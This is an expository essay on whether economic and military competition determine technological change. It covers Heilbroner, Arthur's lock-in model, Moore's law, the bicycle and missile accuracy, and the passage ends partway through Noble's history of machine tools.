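# Technological determinism and local choice: how far economic and military competition constrain long-run outcomes

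## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Technological determinism is a family of views about history that stress, to different degrees, that technology develops independently of anyone's intentions and shapes the societies that use it. These views address the question that opens the political scientist Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015): who, if anyone, controls technological change?

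Everyday experience suggests both that people can take up or leave a technology and that technology has a direction over the long run, and these two answers seem to conflict. No law stops a farmer today from ploughing with horses, and she can do so if she likes the work and can live on the income. Yet farms across the rich world switched to tractors during the twentieth century without any parliament, company or farmers' union deciding that they all should, and refusals like hers barely show in that trend.

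Dafoe listed other long-run trends in a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The maximum energy that a civilisation can process has risen over history, and so have the height of buildings, the durability of materials and the speed of transport. Some technologies also seem bound to come after others; it is hard to imagine nuclear power before coal power. Dafoe doubts that these trends are just the sum of people's efforts to get what they wanted, partly because some of them were bad for the people who lived through them. The shift from foraging to farming probably left the median person less healthy for much of the time up to the Industrial Revolution, and it gave rise to inequality and warfare. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why people could not stop a trend if they hated where it was going, since technology, at least so far, has no agency of its own and people perform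 every act that makes up the trend.

### What the word "technology" covers

Part of the disagreement over technological determinism comes from different uses of the word "technology". In its narrowest sense, a technology is an artefact, a physical thing such as a plough or a microchip. It can also be a technique, a way of doing something that may need hardly any equipment, such as crop rotation or double-entry bookkeeping. Some writers also include institutions, the rules and roles that coordinate people, such as a patent office or a conscript army. A sociotechnical system consists of artefacts together with the skills, routines and institutions that make them work. The philosopher Philip Brey (2003), in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, gives voting as an example. Voting equipment helps settle whether people get to vote, what counts as a vote and whether it enters the tally, and one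 cannot describe what the equipment does without describing the election around it.

Dafoe defines technology by function, meaning what a thing or an arrangement enables people to do. This definition suits the trends he wants to explain. A horse, a locomotive and an airliner share almost no parts or materials, and they form a series only because each carries people faster than the one before. If technology meant only physical objects, it would be hard to say what had advanced. That narrower definition would also leave out much that gives one society an advantage over another, since an army can win through better drill as well as better guns, and its enemies have to respond in either case.

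In *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that a theory is truly technological only if it means artefacts by "technology". If the word also covers production processes or forms of organisation, the supposed cause already includes part of society, and "technology shapes society" may mean only that one part of society shapes another. Defining technology by its function creates a different problem. If "technology" means whatever works, the claim that technology works better over time is uninformative unless someone names the function beforehand, such as speed, crop yield or the range of a gun, and then checks whether it rose.

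### Two claims under one name

Technological determinism combines two claims. The first is that technology develops on its own, in the sense that its course would have been much the same whatever particular people had intended. The usual illustration is Moore's law, which describes how the number of components on a leading microchip doubles in a fixed period, at first a year and later about 18 months. In *Introductory essay*, which opens a collection on the social shaping of technology, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) observe that people often treat the law as close to a law of nature. The second claim is that technologies, once in use, change how people live together.

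A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the authorities built the straight boulevards of Paris in good part to suppress riots, because cavalry could then reach the different quarters of the city more easily. Such boulevards shape political life long after their planners are dead, but they did not develop on their own, because a government chose to build them for their effect. Conversely, someone might think that chips improve on a schedule nobody can alter, but that each society is free to decide what it does with them.

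The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman consider determinism partly true as a theory of society, because technology matters to human relations as well as to material comfort. They consider it mistaken as a theory of technology, because it assumes that technical change reaches society from outside. They also think this mistake is harmful, because people who believe that technology simply changes will ask how to adapt to it and stop asking how to shape it, and a large part of life will then no longer be treated as political. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe replies that a naive model of what is possible harms groups that want to shape history, because they will put their effort where the system pushes back just as hard. Both arguments concern the effects of believing in determinism, so one could accept either without knowing whether determinism is true.

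### Hard and soft versions

A hard determinist holds that a given technology produces a given social result. MacKenzie and Wajcman test this idea on the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. Before the stirrup, a rider who swung a sword too vigorously risked falling off. The stirrup made horse and rider a single fighting unit, but an expensive one that required armour, war horses and years of training. On White's account, feudal society arose to support the warriors who fought this way. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Explaining the Frankish case requires other conditions, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and the possibility of seizing land and giving it to knights. A simple theory of cause and effect cannot explain why the same artefact led to different societies.

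Bimber defined the hard version more strictly still. He distinguished three accounts of technological determinism. The "normative" account holds that standards such as efficiency and productivity have become independent of political and ethical judgement. The "unintended consequences" account holds only that nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology. Bimber argued that neither should be called determinism, because the first is about people's values and the second is about the limits of foresight. He reserved the term for the "nomological" account, from the Greek for law, which holds that the state of technology and the laws of nature together permit only one future course for society. Bimber took Karl Marx's thought as his test case and concluded that a theory of history that met this standard would be implausible. He advised scholars to discuss the social effects of technology without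 the language of determinism.

In their introduction to *Does Technology Drive History?*, Smith and Marx kept the term "technological determinism" but distinguished degrees of it. Hard determinists attribute the power to bring about change to technology itself, while soft determinists treat technology as one important cause among economic, political and cultural ones. Fernando Paragas and Trisha Lin went further in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*. They surveyed arguments about new media and found a continuum between technological and social determinism where others had seen a dichotomy. Dafoe also treats determinism as a matter of degree, using the term for claims that put greater emphasis on technology's independence and its power to shape society.

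This usage fits how most people in the debate argue, and it makes determinism harder to refute. If Anglo-Saxon England had stirrups but no feudalism, the hard version is false, but the soft version could still be true, as it could despite almost any single counterexample. Hardly anyone denies that technology and society influence each other, so a soft determinist who claims only that has said very little. The claim becomes testable when she specifies how strong the influence is, over what period, and how it works.

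### Levels of analysis

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa surveyed about ten years of writing on technology. His main finding was that authors who took a large-scale view tended to give technology a causal role in history, whereas that role was missing from close-up studies and, he thought, could not have appeared in them. Views also varied by discipline. Philosophers of technology were the most enthusiastic determinists. Among historians, those who studied business were the most determinist, since they traced the structure of the modern firm to its technology. Those who studied labour were the least, and described workers who blunted, transformed or rejected what managers tried to introduce. Urban historians and historians of science and technology came in between.

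If he was right, neither side can win the argument by producing more of its own kind of study. If close-up studies cannot detect an independent force in technology, a hundred that find none add little to the first. The method of large-scale histories may also shape what they find. Misa, whom Brey quotes, warned that historians working at this scale tend to credit people with more rationality than they had and to find a function for whatever they did, so the historian may have supplied the order in the story. He called close-up studies, by contrast, "disorder-respecting".

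Dafoe draws a more hopeful conclusion, using traffic and the tide as analogies. A passenger in a car would see the driver freely choose her route, speed and lane, while a pilot overhead might see a jam that forms at the same hour every weekday, though no driver intends it. Similarly, a person on a beach who follows single ripples will see water running in all directions and may not notice that the tide is coming in. The passenger and the pilot can both be right, because one is describing a single car and the other the flow of several thousand. In the same way, a historian may show that an invention could have turned out otherwise at every step, and a colleague may show that transport has grown steadily faster, without either refuting the other.

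The analogies show that the two findings are compatible, but not that both are true. Physicists can explain what causes the tide. Anyone who believes that technology has a long-run trend must also explain what causes it. Otherwise the trend might be a run of accidents or a pattern that historians have read into the record. Dafoe proposes economic and military competition as the cause.

There is also a case for not choosing between close-up and large-scale studies. Brey argues that close-up studies give incomplete explanations, because they describe what engineers and buyers wanted but leave out the wider culture and economy needed to explain why they wanted it. Following the historian Paul Edwards, he adds that modern people deal with one another through power grids, banks and communication networks that are too large for close-up study. Large-scale theories, however, treat "Technology" as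 a single thing and make the same generalisations about vacuum cleaners and gene splicing. In his chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?*, Misa proposed studying intermediate institutions, between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state, where he expected scholars could best see influence running in both directions.

### A critic's term

Dafoe also reviewed how scholars used the phrase. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" within three leading journals, *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*, and took the 20 highest-ranked references from each, 60 in all. He concluded that "technological determinism" is predominantly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain kinds of claim. The sample is small, and all three journals serve the field in which close-up studies flourished.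 A search of philosophy journals might have gone differently, given what Misa found about philosophers. Dafoe also did the reviewing himself and wanted to rescue the term. A survey of usage can't show whether determinism is correct. His conclusion does fit his experience as a doctoral student at Cornell, where, he told 80,000 Hours, his department treated determinism as a straw man that nobody seriously defended. He thinks scholars dropped the large-scale questions along with the label, and that historians of technology have done little work on them since.

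Perspectives on History (2014), the magazine of the American Historical Association, reported that belief in technological determinism is widespread among the public, although most research in the field undermines it. It argued that technology would have no history if it had no human causes. People who hold the belief rarely use the academic term for it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of an October 2025 video lecture in which US senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class, and notes that he never uses the term.

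### Where the views part

If we set the label aside, four views remain. Some writers hold that certain inventions have to precede others, so the sequence would be much the same whoever did the inventing. Social constructivists hold that the interests and interpretations of social groups decide what a technology becomes. Their best-known case is the early bicycle, whose eventual shape nobody could have predicted. Dafoe holds that competition selects among the choices people make, because groups that decline an advantage tend to lose ground to groups that take it. The fourth view is that competition does have this effect, but its terms aren't fixed. Rivals can sometimes change the rules they compete under, which lets them make choices that would have put any one of them at too great a disadvantage alone.

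These views disagree about whether the long-run direction comes from the nature of the problems inventors face, the wishes of particular groups, or rivalry. They also disagree about what a refusal proves. The farmer with her horses makes a local choice, a decision that one person, firm or state can make whatever its rivals do. She is also holding back, since she declines a technology that would give her a competitive advantage. For a constructivist, her case is evidence that people can say no. Someone who believes in selection will ask whether the farm is still there in thirty years and whether anyone copied it. The answer depends on how harsh competition is, and it may differ between farms, companies and states, some of which have held back for a very long time. It could also depend on the neighbours. If every farmer in the valley had agreed to keep horses, none would have been at a disadvantage,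 but each would have had a reason to buy a tractor before the others did.

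## The view that technology follows an order of its own

Between the 1930s and the 1970s, several writers argued that technology had a direction of its own, which people served more than they steered. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the claim most strongly. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used the word "technique" for all the methods arrived at by reasoning that are the most efficient of their time, in any field from steelmaking to propaganda. He argued that once engineers or surgeons can measure two methods against each other, the choice is settled, because nobody who wants the result has a reason to prefer the worse method. Ellul called this the automatism of technical choice. In his account, a manager who signs the order for a new machine is only recording which machine did better in the trial. Each improvement also creates problems that people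 address with more technique, as they address crowded streets with traffic engineering, so technique as a whole grows without anyone having planned it.

The American critic Lewis Mumford asked why people put up with this. In "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics" (1964), he contrasted small-scale methods, which rest on the skill of the people who use them, with vast systems under central command, an early example being the labour gangs that built the pyramids. He argued that modern systems keep people loyal with a "magnificent bribe" of food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities no earlier society could supply, provided they ask for nothing the system does not offer. Mumford thought people could still refuse the bribe, which makes him less of a determinist than Ellul. His account is hard to test, though, because people would behave the same way if they had simply judged the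 goods worth having.

The political theorist Langdon Winner reviewed this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and drew from it the more modest idea of technological drift. Inventors cannot foresee most of what their inventions will do, and new inventions arrive before anyone has understood the previous ones. Society ends up on a "sea of unintended consequences", a phrase Dafoe quoted to 80,000 Hours. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to the means they already have. For example, a power company with spare capacity might urge its customers to use more electricity. Dafoe reads drift as a loss of control without a direction, in which unforeseen consequences would push society one way and then another. On that reading, the long rise in the speed of transport needs some other explanation.

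### Heilbroner's single avenue

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technologies have to appear in a fixed order, a claim that historians could check. Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Before asking whether that was true, Heilbroner asked why the steam-mill came after the hand-mill. He answered that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, no society could reach the hydroelectric plant before it had mastered the steam-mill, or nuclear power before it had lived with electricity. The article renewed the debate among historians of technology, and *Does Technology Drive History?* reprinted it in 1994.

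Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, so he began with simultaneous invention. Inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, which suggests that they work along a common frontier of knowledge. Related methods also appear in clusters. He quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive, and asked how they could have arrived in such groups if each had been an accident.

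His next argument was that technology advances in small steps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700, and most advances look like small additions to what people already had. This is weaker evidence for a fixed order than it seems, because almost any invention looks like a small step once we know what came before it, and small steps could lead in many different directions.

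Heilbroner also thought technology predictable. He wrote that many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what people would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* recounts that the US Air Force had already tried such forecasting in the early 1950s, plotting past progress and extending the curves. New aircraft took decades to design and deliver, and the generals wanted to know what to pay for. Extending the speed curve in 1955 would have given roughly correct forecasts for about twenty years. But the speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and no airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003.

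Heilbroner explained the sequence by pointing out that a society needs both knowledge of the principle behind a machine and the skill and industry to build it. Hero of Alexandria had a steam device in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders accurate enough for a piston to fit, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get. Other industries must also be able to change along with the new machine, which requires a division of labour and a stock of capital, both of which develop slowly.

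The argument from prerequisites is the soundest part of the case. A nuclear power station boils water to drive a turbine, so its builders needed turbines and generators as well as the discovery of the neutron in 1932, and all of these came out of an age of coal and steam. But prerequisites fix the order only of things that depend on one another. The telephone and the bicycle did not, so either could have come first. This partial order allows many possible histories, whereas Heilbroner saw only one path. A society can also skip stages if people elsewhere have already worked through them. Many Africans, for example, bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline.

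Heilbroner limited his own claim. French and English makers independently introduced interchangeable parts, but the method became established only in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He also confined the problem of determinism to one period of history. Before capitalism, he argued, no institution steadily directed people's inventiveness towards production. The market then did so, and it spread each improvement without anyone deciding that it should. An order among inventions therefore cannot produce a trend unless something keeps people moving along it, and Dafoe's theory of competition is meant to explain what does.

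### Inventions with more than one inventor

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both worked out, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that, since the supply of gifted people changes little from one generation to the next, the timing of an invention must depend mainly on the ideas and devices already available. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that when a discovery has a single author, it is often only because rivals stopped work when they saw that someone else had finished first.

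Merton and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, the Poisson distribution predicts that two people will touch the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. Merton's counts of discoveries made by two, three and four people were 179, 51 and 17. The formula also predicts that 368 apples will go untouched. If invention works like this, a long list of multiples shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but we should expect such a list even when more than a third of possible inventions go unmade for the time being.

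The inventors on these lists also worked in similar circumstances. Bell and Gray both came to the telephone through work on the telegraph, in the same country and for the same market. Since Gray reached it at about the same time, the telephone did not depend on Bell, but it may have depended on conditions in nineteenth-century America. Societies that had no contact with each other provide a better test. People began farming independently in the Middle East, China and the Americas, and they invented writing independently in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica. But Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small clay figures, and nobody there seems to have built carts, perhaps because there were no animals to pull them. The Incas ran a large empire using knotted cords, without writing in the usual sense. Heilbroner suggested in a footnote that science had developed in a roughly parallel order in Greece, China,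 the Arab world and the modern West, but he called this a risky guess, and those cultures did learn from one another.

### Moore's law

In a 2005 article, the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi used Moore's law to challenge his own profession. Historians of technology hold that politics and culture shape technical change, but the number of components on a chip had risen exponentially since the 1960s through every political and cultural upheaval. Ceruzzi suggested that the historians' view, social constructivism, might be an emperor without clothes. In a later piece for the IT History Society, *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, he wrote that he did not believe this and had meant to provoke. But he said that the law unnerves historians, himself included, and that he still wanted to know what drove the growth.

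The number of components per chip grew exponentially, but not at the constant rate for which Moore's law is known. Mollick (2006) found that Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, based his first forecast in 1965 on five data points. Larger chips spread the cost of a silicon wafer over more components but are more likely to contain a flaw, so at any time there is a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Moore thought this number would double every year, then changed the period to two years in 1975. Nobody Mollick asked could trace the popular figure of 18 months to a source. Moore also left the years 1965 to 1968 blank on his graph, because no product of that time came close to the limit he wanted to show. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph for a wide readership in 1977 without the context that explained the gap. In Mollick's own sample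 of 43 memory chips, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the doubling took about 26 months.

Ceruzzi's critics reply that the industry kept pace with Moore's law because it planned to. Intel could stay on schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines for smaller circuits. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his associates promoted the law across the industry and set up national and international roadmaps to follow it. Suppliers who expected the next generation of chips in two years would have equipment ready by then, and chip makers who expected that equipment would design for it, so each group would fulfill the other's expectations.

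Firms that fell behind lost market share to their rivals. American firms were late with the 64K memory chip around 1980. In earlier years their delay would have held back the whole generation of chips, but Mollick recounts that Japanese firms, which had improved an older design, reached the market almost two years ahead of them. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world market for such memory.

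Planning can explain why chips improved so regularly, but not why those improvements were possible. Aircraft makers had schedules too, but aircraft speeds levelled off. Chip makers could keep to their schedules because transistors still worked as engineers shrank them, and for decades smaller transistors also used less power. These power savings largely ended around 2005. Misa (2019) dates Moore's law from 1975 to 2005 and treats it as the product of a technical, economic and political era, while looking for a middle ground between determinism and constructivism. The trend therefore had both physical and social causes, and it could have changed if either had failed.

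Dafoe uses the falling cost of computing to explain when neural networks succeeded. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers understood how to train them by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's connections little by little to reduce its errors, long before computing was cheap enough for the method to make much difference. He also thought the breakthroughs were unlikely to come much later than they did, because any doctoral student could by then afford to experiment. The history fits his claim that researchers had to wait for cheaper computing. Researchers popularised the key training method in 1986, and in 2012 a network trained on two graphics cards won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But those cards existed because people wanted better video games. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they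 suit the hardware of the day, so chips for a different market could have favoured a different idea.

### Increasing returns

Hooker's argument is a case of path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on early events that could have gone otherwise. Path dependence is the main objection to the idea that technology follows a fixed order. The economist W. Brian Arthur formalized it in 1989. He started from increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, because its makers gain experience, its price falls, and spare parts and trained workers become easier to find.

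Suppose that two new technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half the customers value A at 10 and B at 7, the other half value B at 10 and A at 7, and the two groups arrive in random order. Each sale of a technology adds 1 to its value for every later customer. The first customers follow their tastes. If A gets four sales ahead by luck, the next customer who prefers B will buy A anyway, because A's four-point lead outweighs her three-point preference. Everyone after her also buys A, so its lead keeps growing, which Arthur called lock-in.

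Until then, A's lead rises or falls by one with each customer, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Eventually one technology must get four ahead, which takes 16 customers on average. Even someone who knew everyone's tastes exactly could not predict which technology would win. Without increasing returns, each would keep about half the market, and the luck of the early arrivals would average out.

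The worse technology can also win. If each earlier sale adds 2 to the value of B but still only 1 to the value of A, 100 sales of B would make it worth more than 200 to any customer, while 100 sales of A would make it worth no more than 110. But there is a one in 16 chance that the first four customers all prefer A. A is then worth at least 11 to the fifth customer and B at most 10, so nobody ever buys B. This result assumes that customers do not look ahead and that nobody owns B. An owner who saw B's potential could give it away to the first few customers and recover the cost later.

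The historian Thomas Hughes described a related process, technological momentum, in large systems. Society can influence a young system, but as the system grows it acquires factories, trained engineers and organisations whose future depends on it, and society then has to adapt to it. Hughes's early example was the German chemical industry. BASF built up equipment and expertise in high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia, above all during the First World War. Its engineers then looked for other uses and turned to making petrol from coal, a costly process that led the company's successor, IG Farben, into an agreement with the Nazi government in 1933. Systems can also lose momentum. Dafoe cites Hughes's history of British electricity, in which local power stations suited the British preference for local control but gave way to a national grid when they became too expensive.

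### Keyboards and reactors

Arthur's model shows that lock-in to an inferior technology is possible, and economists have argued for decades over whether it has happened. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David offered the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Its designers arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to keep the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Typists learned the layout because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, so it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited wartime US Navy tests in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within about ten days.

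Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined those tests in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had compared its groups of typists badly and that Dvorak himself, then a Navy officer, had probably been involved. In a 1956 study for the US government, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed about four weeks to regain their old speed, and afterwards they improved less than QWERTY typists who had extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about whether keeping QWERTY was wasteful. But their evidence leaves David's history of the layout mostly intact, because if the two keyboards are about equally good, there was no technical reason for the world to settle on QWERTY.

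The economist Robin Cowan made a weightier case in 1990 about light-water nuclear reactors, which use ordinary water to carry off heat and slow the neutrons. The US Navy chose the design because it was compact enough for a submarine. When the American government wanted a civilian reactor quickly, for Cold War prestige, light water was the design its engineers knew best. Subsidies then helped it spread to Europe, where France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors at the end of the 1960s. Cowan cited engineers who thought that gas-cooled or heavy-water designs might have been better. Today's costs cannot settle the question, because builders have had far more practice with light water, and any cost advantage may come from that practice rather than from the design.

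In 2025 Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that many claims of path dependence are probably overstated. He said some technologies were much more viable than others, so even heavy early investment in another path would often have left us where we are. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that determined investors might have brought electric cars forward by five or ten years. The history of the electric car fits Dafoe's view reasonably well. American makers built more electric cars than petrol ones in 1900, but their heavy lead batteries gave them a short range, and the lithium-ion battery reached the market only in 1991. Solar power, which Dafoe also mentions, fits his view less well. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of the total capacity built, so earlier buyers would probably have made them cheap earlier.

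Lock-in is also hard to see from within. Ceruzzi (2008) remarked that almost every device now uses a computer architecture from the 1960s, which makes it difficult to imagine any other. People would find it difficult whether the architecture was the only good one or just the one that got ahead.

### Iron weapons

A fixed order of inventions would not by itself determine their social effects. Over several thousand years states tended to become larger and more hierarchical. Bronze weapons reinforced this trend because bronze requires tin, which is scarce and often came from far away, so a ruler who controlled the supply could equip a small elite of charioteers. Iron ore is common, and the historian William McNeill argued in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982) that ordinary farmers and herdsmen could afford metal arms once smiths learned to work iron after about 1200 BC. Iron weapons thus favoured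 smaller, less hierarchical polities over the old chariot kingdoms.

Archaeologists have since cast doubt on part of this story, because several of those kingdoms fell before iron weapons were common, and the breakdown of the tin trade may have encouraged people to use iron. The reversal was also temporary, since by the seventh century BC Assyria ruled a vast empire with iron-armed troops. But if McNeill is even partly right, iron followed bronze as expected and still moved political life against the prevailing trend for several centuries.

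### Order, timing and design

The evidence supports a fixed order where one technology needs another, but there is little evidence about other cases. The case for fixed timing, even roughly, is weaker, because an invention cannot come before its prerequisites but may come long after them. The historian Anton Howes gives the example of the flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733 and which greatly sped up weaving. It needed little more than wood and cord, so weavers could have made one many centuries earlier. To test Dafoe's claim that breakthroughs have a time window, historians could take a large sample of inventions, including obscure ones, and measure the gap between each invention and its last prerequisite. Short gaps would show that timing is nearly fixed, while many gaps as long as the flying shuttle's would mean that timing depends greatly on whether anyone is looking for the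 invention.

Design needs a different test, because two designs can serve the same function equally well. Railways spread to every industrial country within about fifty years of the Liverpool and Manchester line opening in 1830, yet Russia, Spain and France settled on different track widths. If countries that start with different designs move to the same one even where switching is expensive, that design was probably better, unless they switched only to match their neighbours. Spain has built most of its high-speed lines since 1992 to the French width, but this lets its trains run into France, so the change does not show that narrower track works better. If countries keep their own designs and lose little by it, the choice was open, and a historian has to explain it by finding out who made it and what they wanted.

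## The view that people and institutions shape technology

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) proposed a method for explaining why a technology took one design when others were possible. They adapted it from the sociology of science, where some researchers had begun to explain true and false beliefs in the same way, without treating a theory's truth as the reason scientists accepted it. Similarly, a historian using Pinch and Bijker's method has to find out who came to agree that a design worked, and how, rather than explain its success by saying that it worked.

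Constructivists begin with the relevant social groups, which are organisations or sets of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact. These groups may include the artefact's opponents as well as its buyers. The same artefact can mean different things to different groups, which constructivists call interpretive flexibility. Something counts as a problem only if some group sees it as one, so groups that understand the artefact differently will ask for different improvements. The disagreement ends in closure, when the groups regard their problems as solved, whether or not an engineer would agree.

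Pinch and Bijker describe this process as variation and selection, much as Dafoe does. But they attribute selection to the judgements of social groups, whereas he attributes it to differences in wealth and military strength.

### The bicycle

The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary and later as the penny-farthing, had pedals fixed to its front wheel, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Its riders were mostly young men "of means and nerve" who rode for sport. More cautious people thought it dangerous because a stone in the road could throw the rider over the handlebars. Most people thought it improper for a woman to ride one, and women rode tricycles instead. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people opposed bicycles altogether. A clergyman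 who toured by bicycle described people throwing stones at him and thrusting sticks into his wheels.

Pinch and Bijker argue that the high-wheeler was in effect two machines, a "macho" one and an unsafe one, and that each led to its own line of designs. Makers who built for sportsmen made the front wheel even higher. Others lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. Buyers at the time did not see these models as steps toward the modern bicycle, though they are easy to arrange that way in hindsight. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a low front wheel and a chain to the rear wheel, like bicycles today, but it failed commercially. Some of the modified high-wheelers that now look odd did go on sale.

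The air tyre helped to settle the bicycle's design. John Dunlop patented his version in 1888 and meant it to reduce vibration, which troubled people on low-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at its sausage shape. Then a racing bicycle fitted with air tyres outpaced all its rivals, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else. The sportsmen and the public had accepted the tyre as a solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. By 1898 "safety bicycle" meant a low-wheeled machine with a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, and nobody had to specify these details. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the safety bicycle's invention as a process that took nineteen years.

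Pinch and Bijker add that this outcome was not logically necessary, since people might have cared less about speed, or doubted that a racetrack was a fair test of it. That is true of the choice of test, but once cyclists had accepted racing as the test, the winner depended on how air-filled rubber behaves on a rough surface, and no group could have changed that by seeing the tyre differently. A chain drive also lets a designer gear a small wheel to go as fast as a large one, which gave the safety bicycle a physical advantage over the high-wheeler. The engineers would be the best test of the two explanations, because they might have changed their minds just because they saw the results, but Pinch and Bijker leave out that part of the story.

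The cycling historian Nick Clayton later criticised their history of the bicycle in the journal *Technology and Culture* (2002) for relying on poor secondary sources, and they defended the method in a reply. The method could still be sound even if Clayton is right, but most students learn it through the bicycle example.

### Missile accuracy

Nobody's survival depended on the bicycle, so someone who believes that competition selects technologies could accept the constructivist account of it in full. Nuclear missiles are a harder case for constructivists, because military rivalry was most intense there and accuracy looks like an obvious advantage. MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that missile accuracy is not a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

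The value of a missile's accuracy depends on the target. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is roughly proportional to Y^(2/3)/CEP², where Y is its explosive yield. Halving the CEP makes the warhead four times as effective, a gain that would otherwise require eight times the yield. An error of a mile hardly matters against a city. High accuracy is therefore worth its cost only to a government that plans to attack silos, and Americans disagreed about whether their government should.

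The US Air Force wanted missiles accurate enough to destroy military targets. The Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, Polaris, entered service in 1960 with a circular error probable (CEP, the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land) of about two nautical miles. That was enough to threaten cities, and for years many of those in charge of the programme saw little reason to pay for more accuracy. Supporters of greater accuracy had to win arguments within the Navy and in Congress before the Navy deployed Trident II in 1990, with a CEP of roughly a hundred metres. The technology also needed promoters such as Charles Stark Draper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who campaigned for inertial guidance when some physicists doubted that it could work. Inertial guidance uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a missile's motion without any outside signal.

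MacKenzie compared inertial navigation in missiles and airliners. Its accuracy improved steeply in missiles but largely stopped improving in airliners, where airlines wanted cheaper and more reliable systems once the existing ones could guide a plane across an ocean. He thought that belief in the missile trend helped to sustain it, because officials who expected the next improvement funded it, much as chip makers planned around Moore's law.

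Even the figures for accuracy were open to dispute. No country had fired a missile over the North Pole at its enemy, so American engineers inferred wartime accuracy from test flights between California and the Marshall Islands. Supporters of crewed bombers had reason to question that inference, and some did. Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, connects the book with the 1990s dispute between scientific realists and social critics of science over how facts come to be. A realist would reply that where a warhead lands does not depend on what the engineers and their critics agree about the tests.

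The Soviet Union is harder for this account to explain. Its design bureaus and armed services differed greatly from the American ones, and its engineers took a different route. They made up for poor accuracy with larger warheads and used star sightings to correct the course of submarine missiles several years before the US Navy did. Yet Soviet missiles also became much more accurate. Since such different institutions moved in the same direction, a common cause seems likely, and rivalry is the obvious candidate. A constructivist could say that the Soviets wanted accuracy partly because the Americans had it, but that makes rivalry part of the explanation. The airliner comparison is better evidence for the constructivist side, because it shows that the technology did not keep improving by itself.

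### Machine tools

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble questioned whether economic competition had led American factories to choose the cheapest way to automate their machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, engineers had two methods to choose from. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape to repeat later. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them as numbers. General Electric had a working record-playback system in the late 1940s, but numerical control, which engineers at MIT demonstrated in 1952, became the standard.

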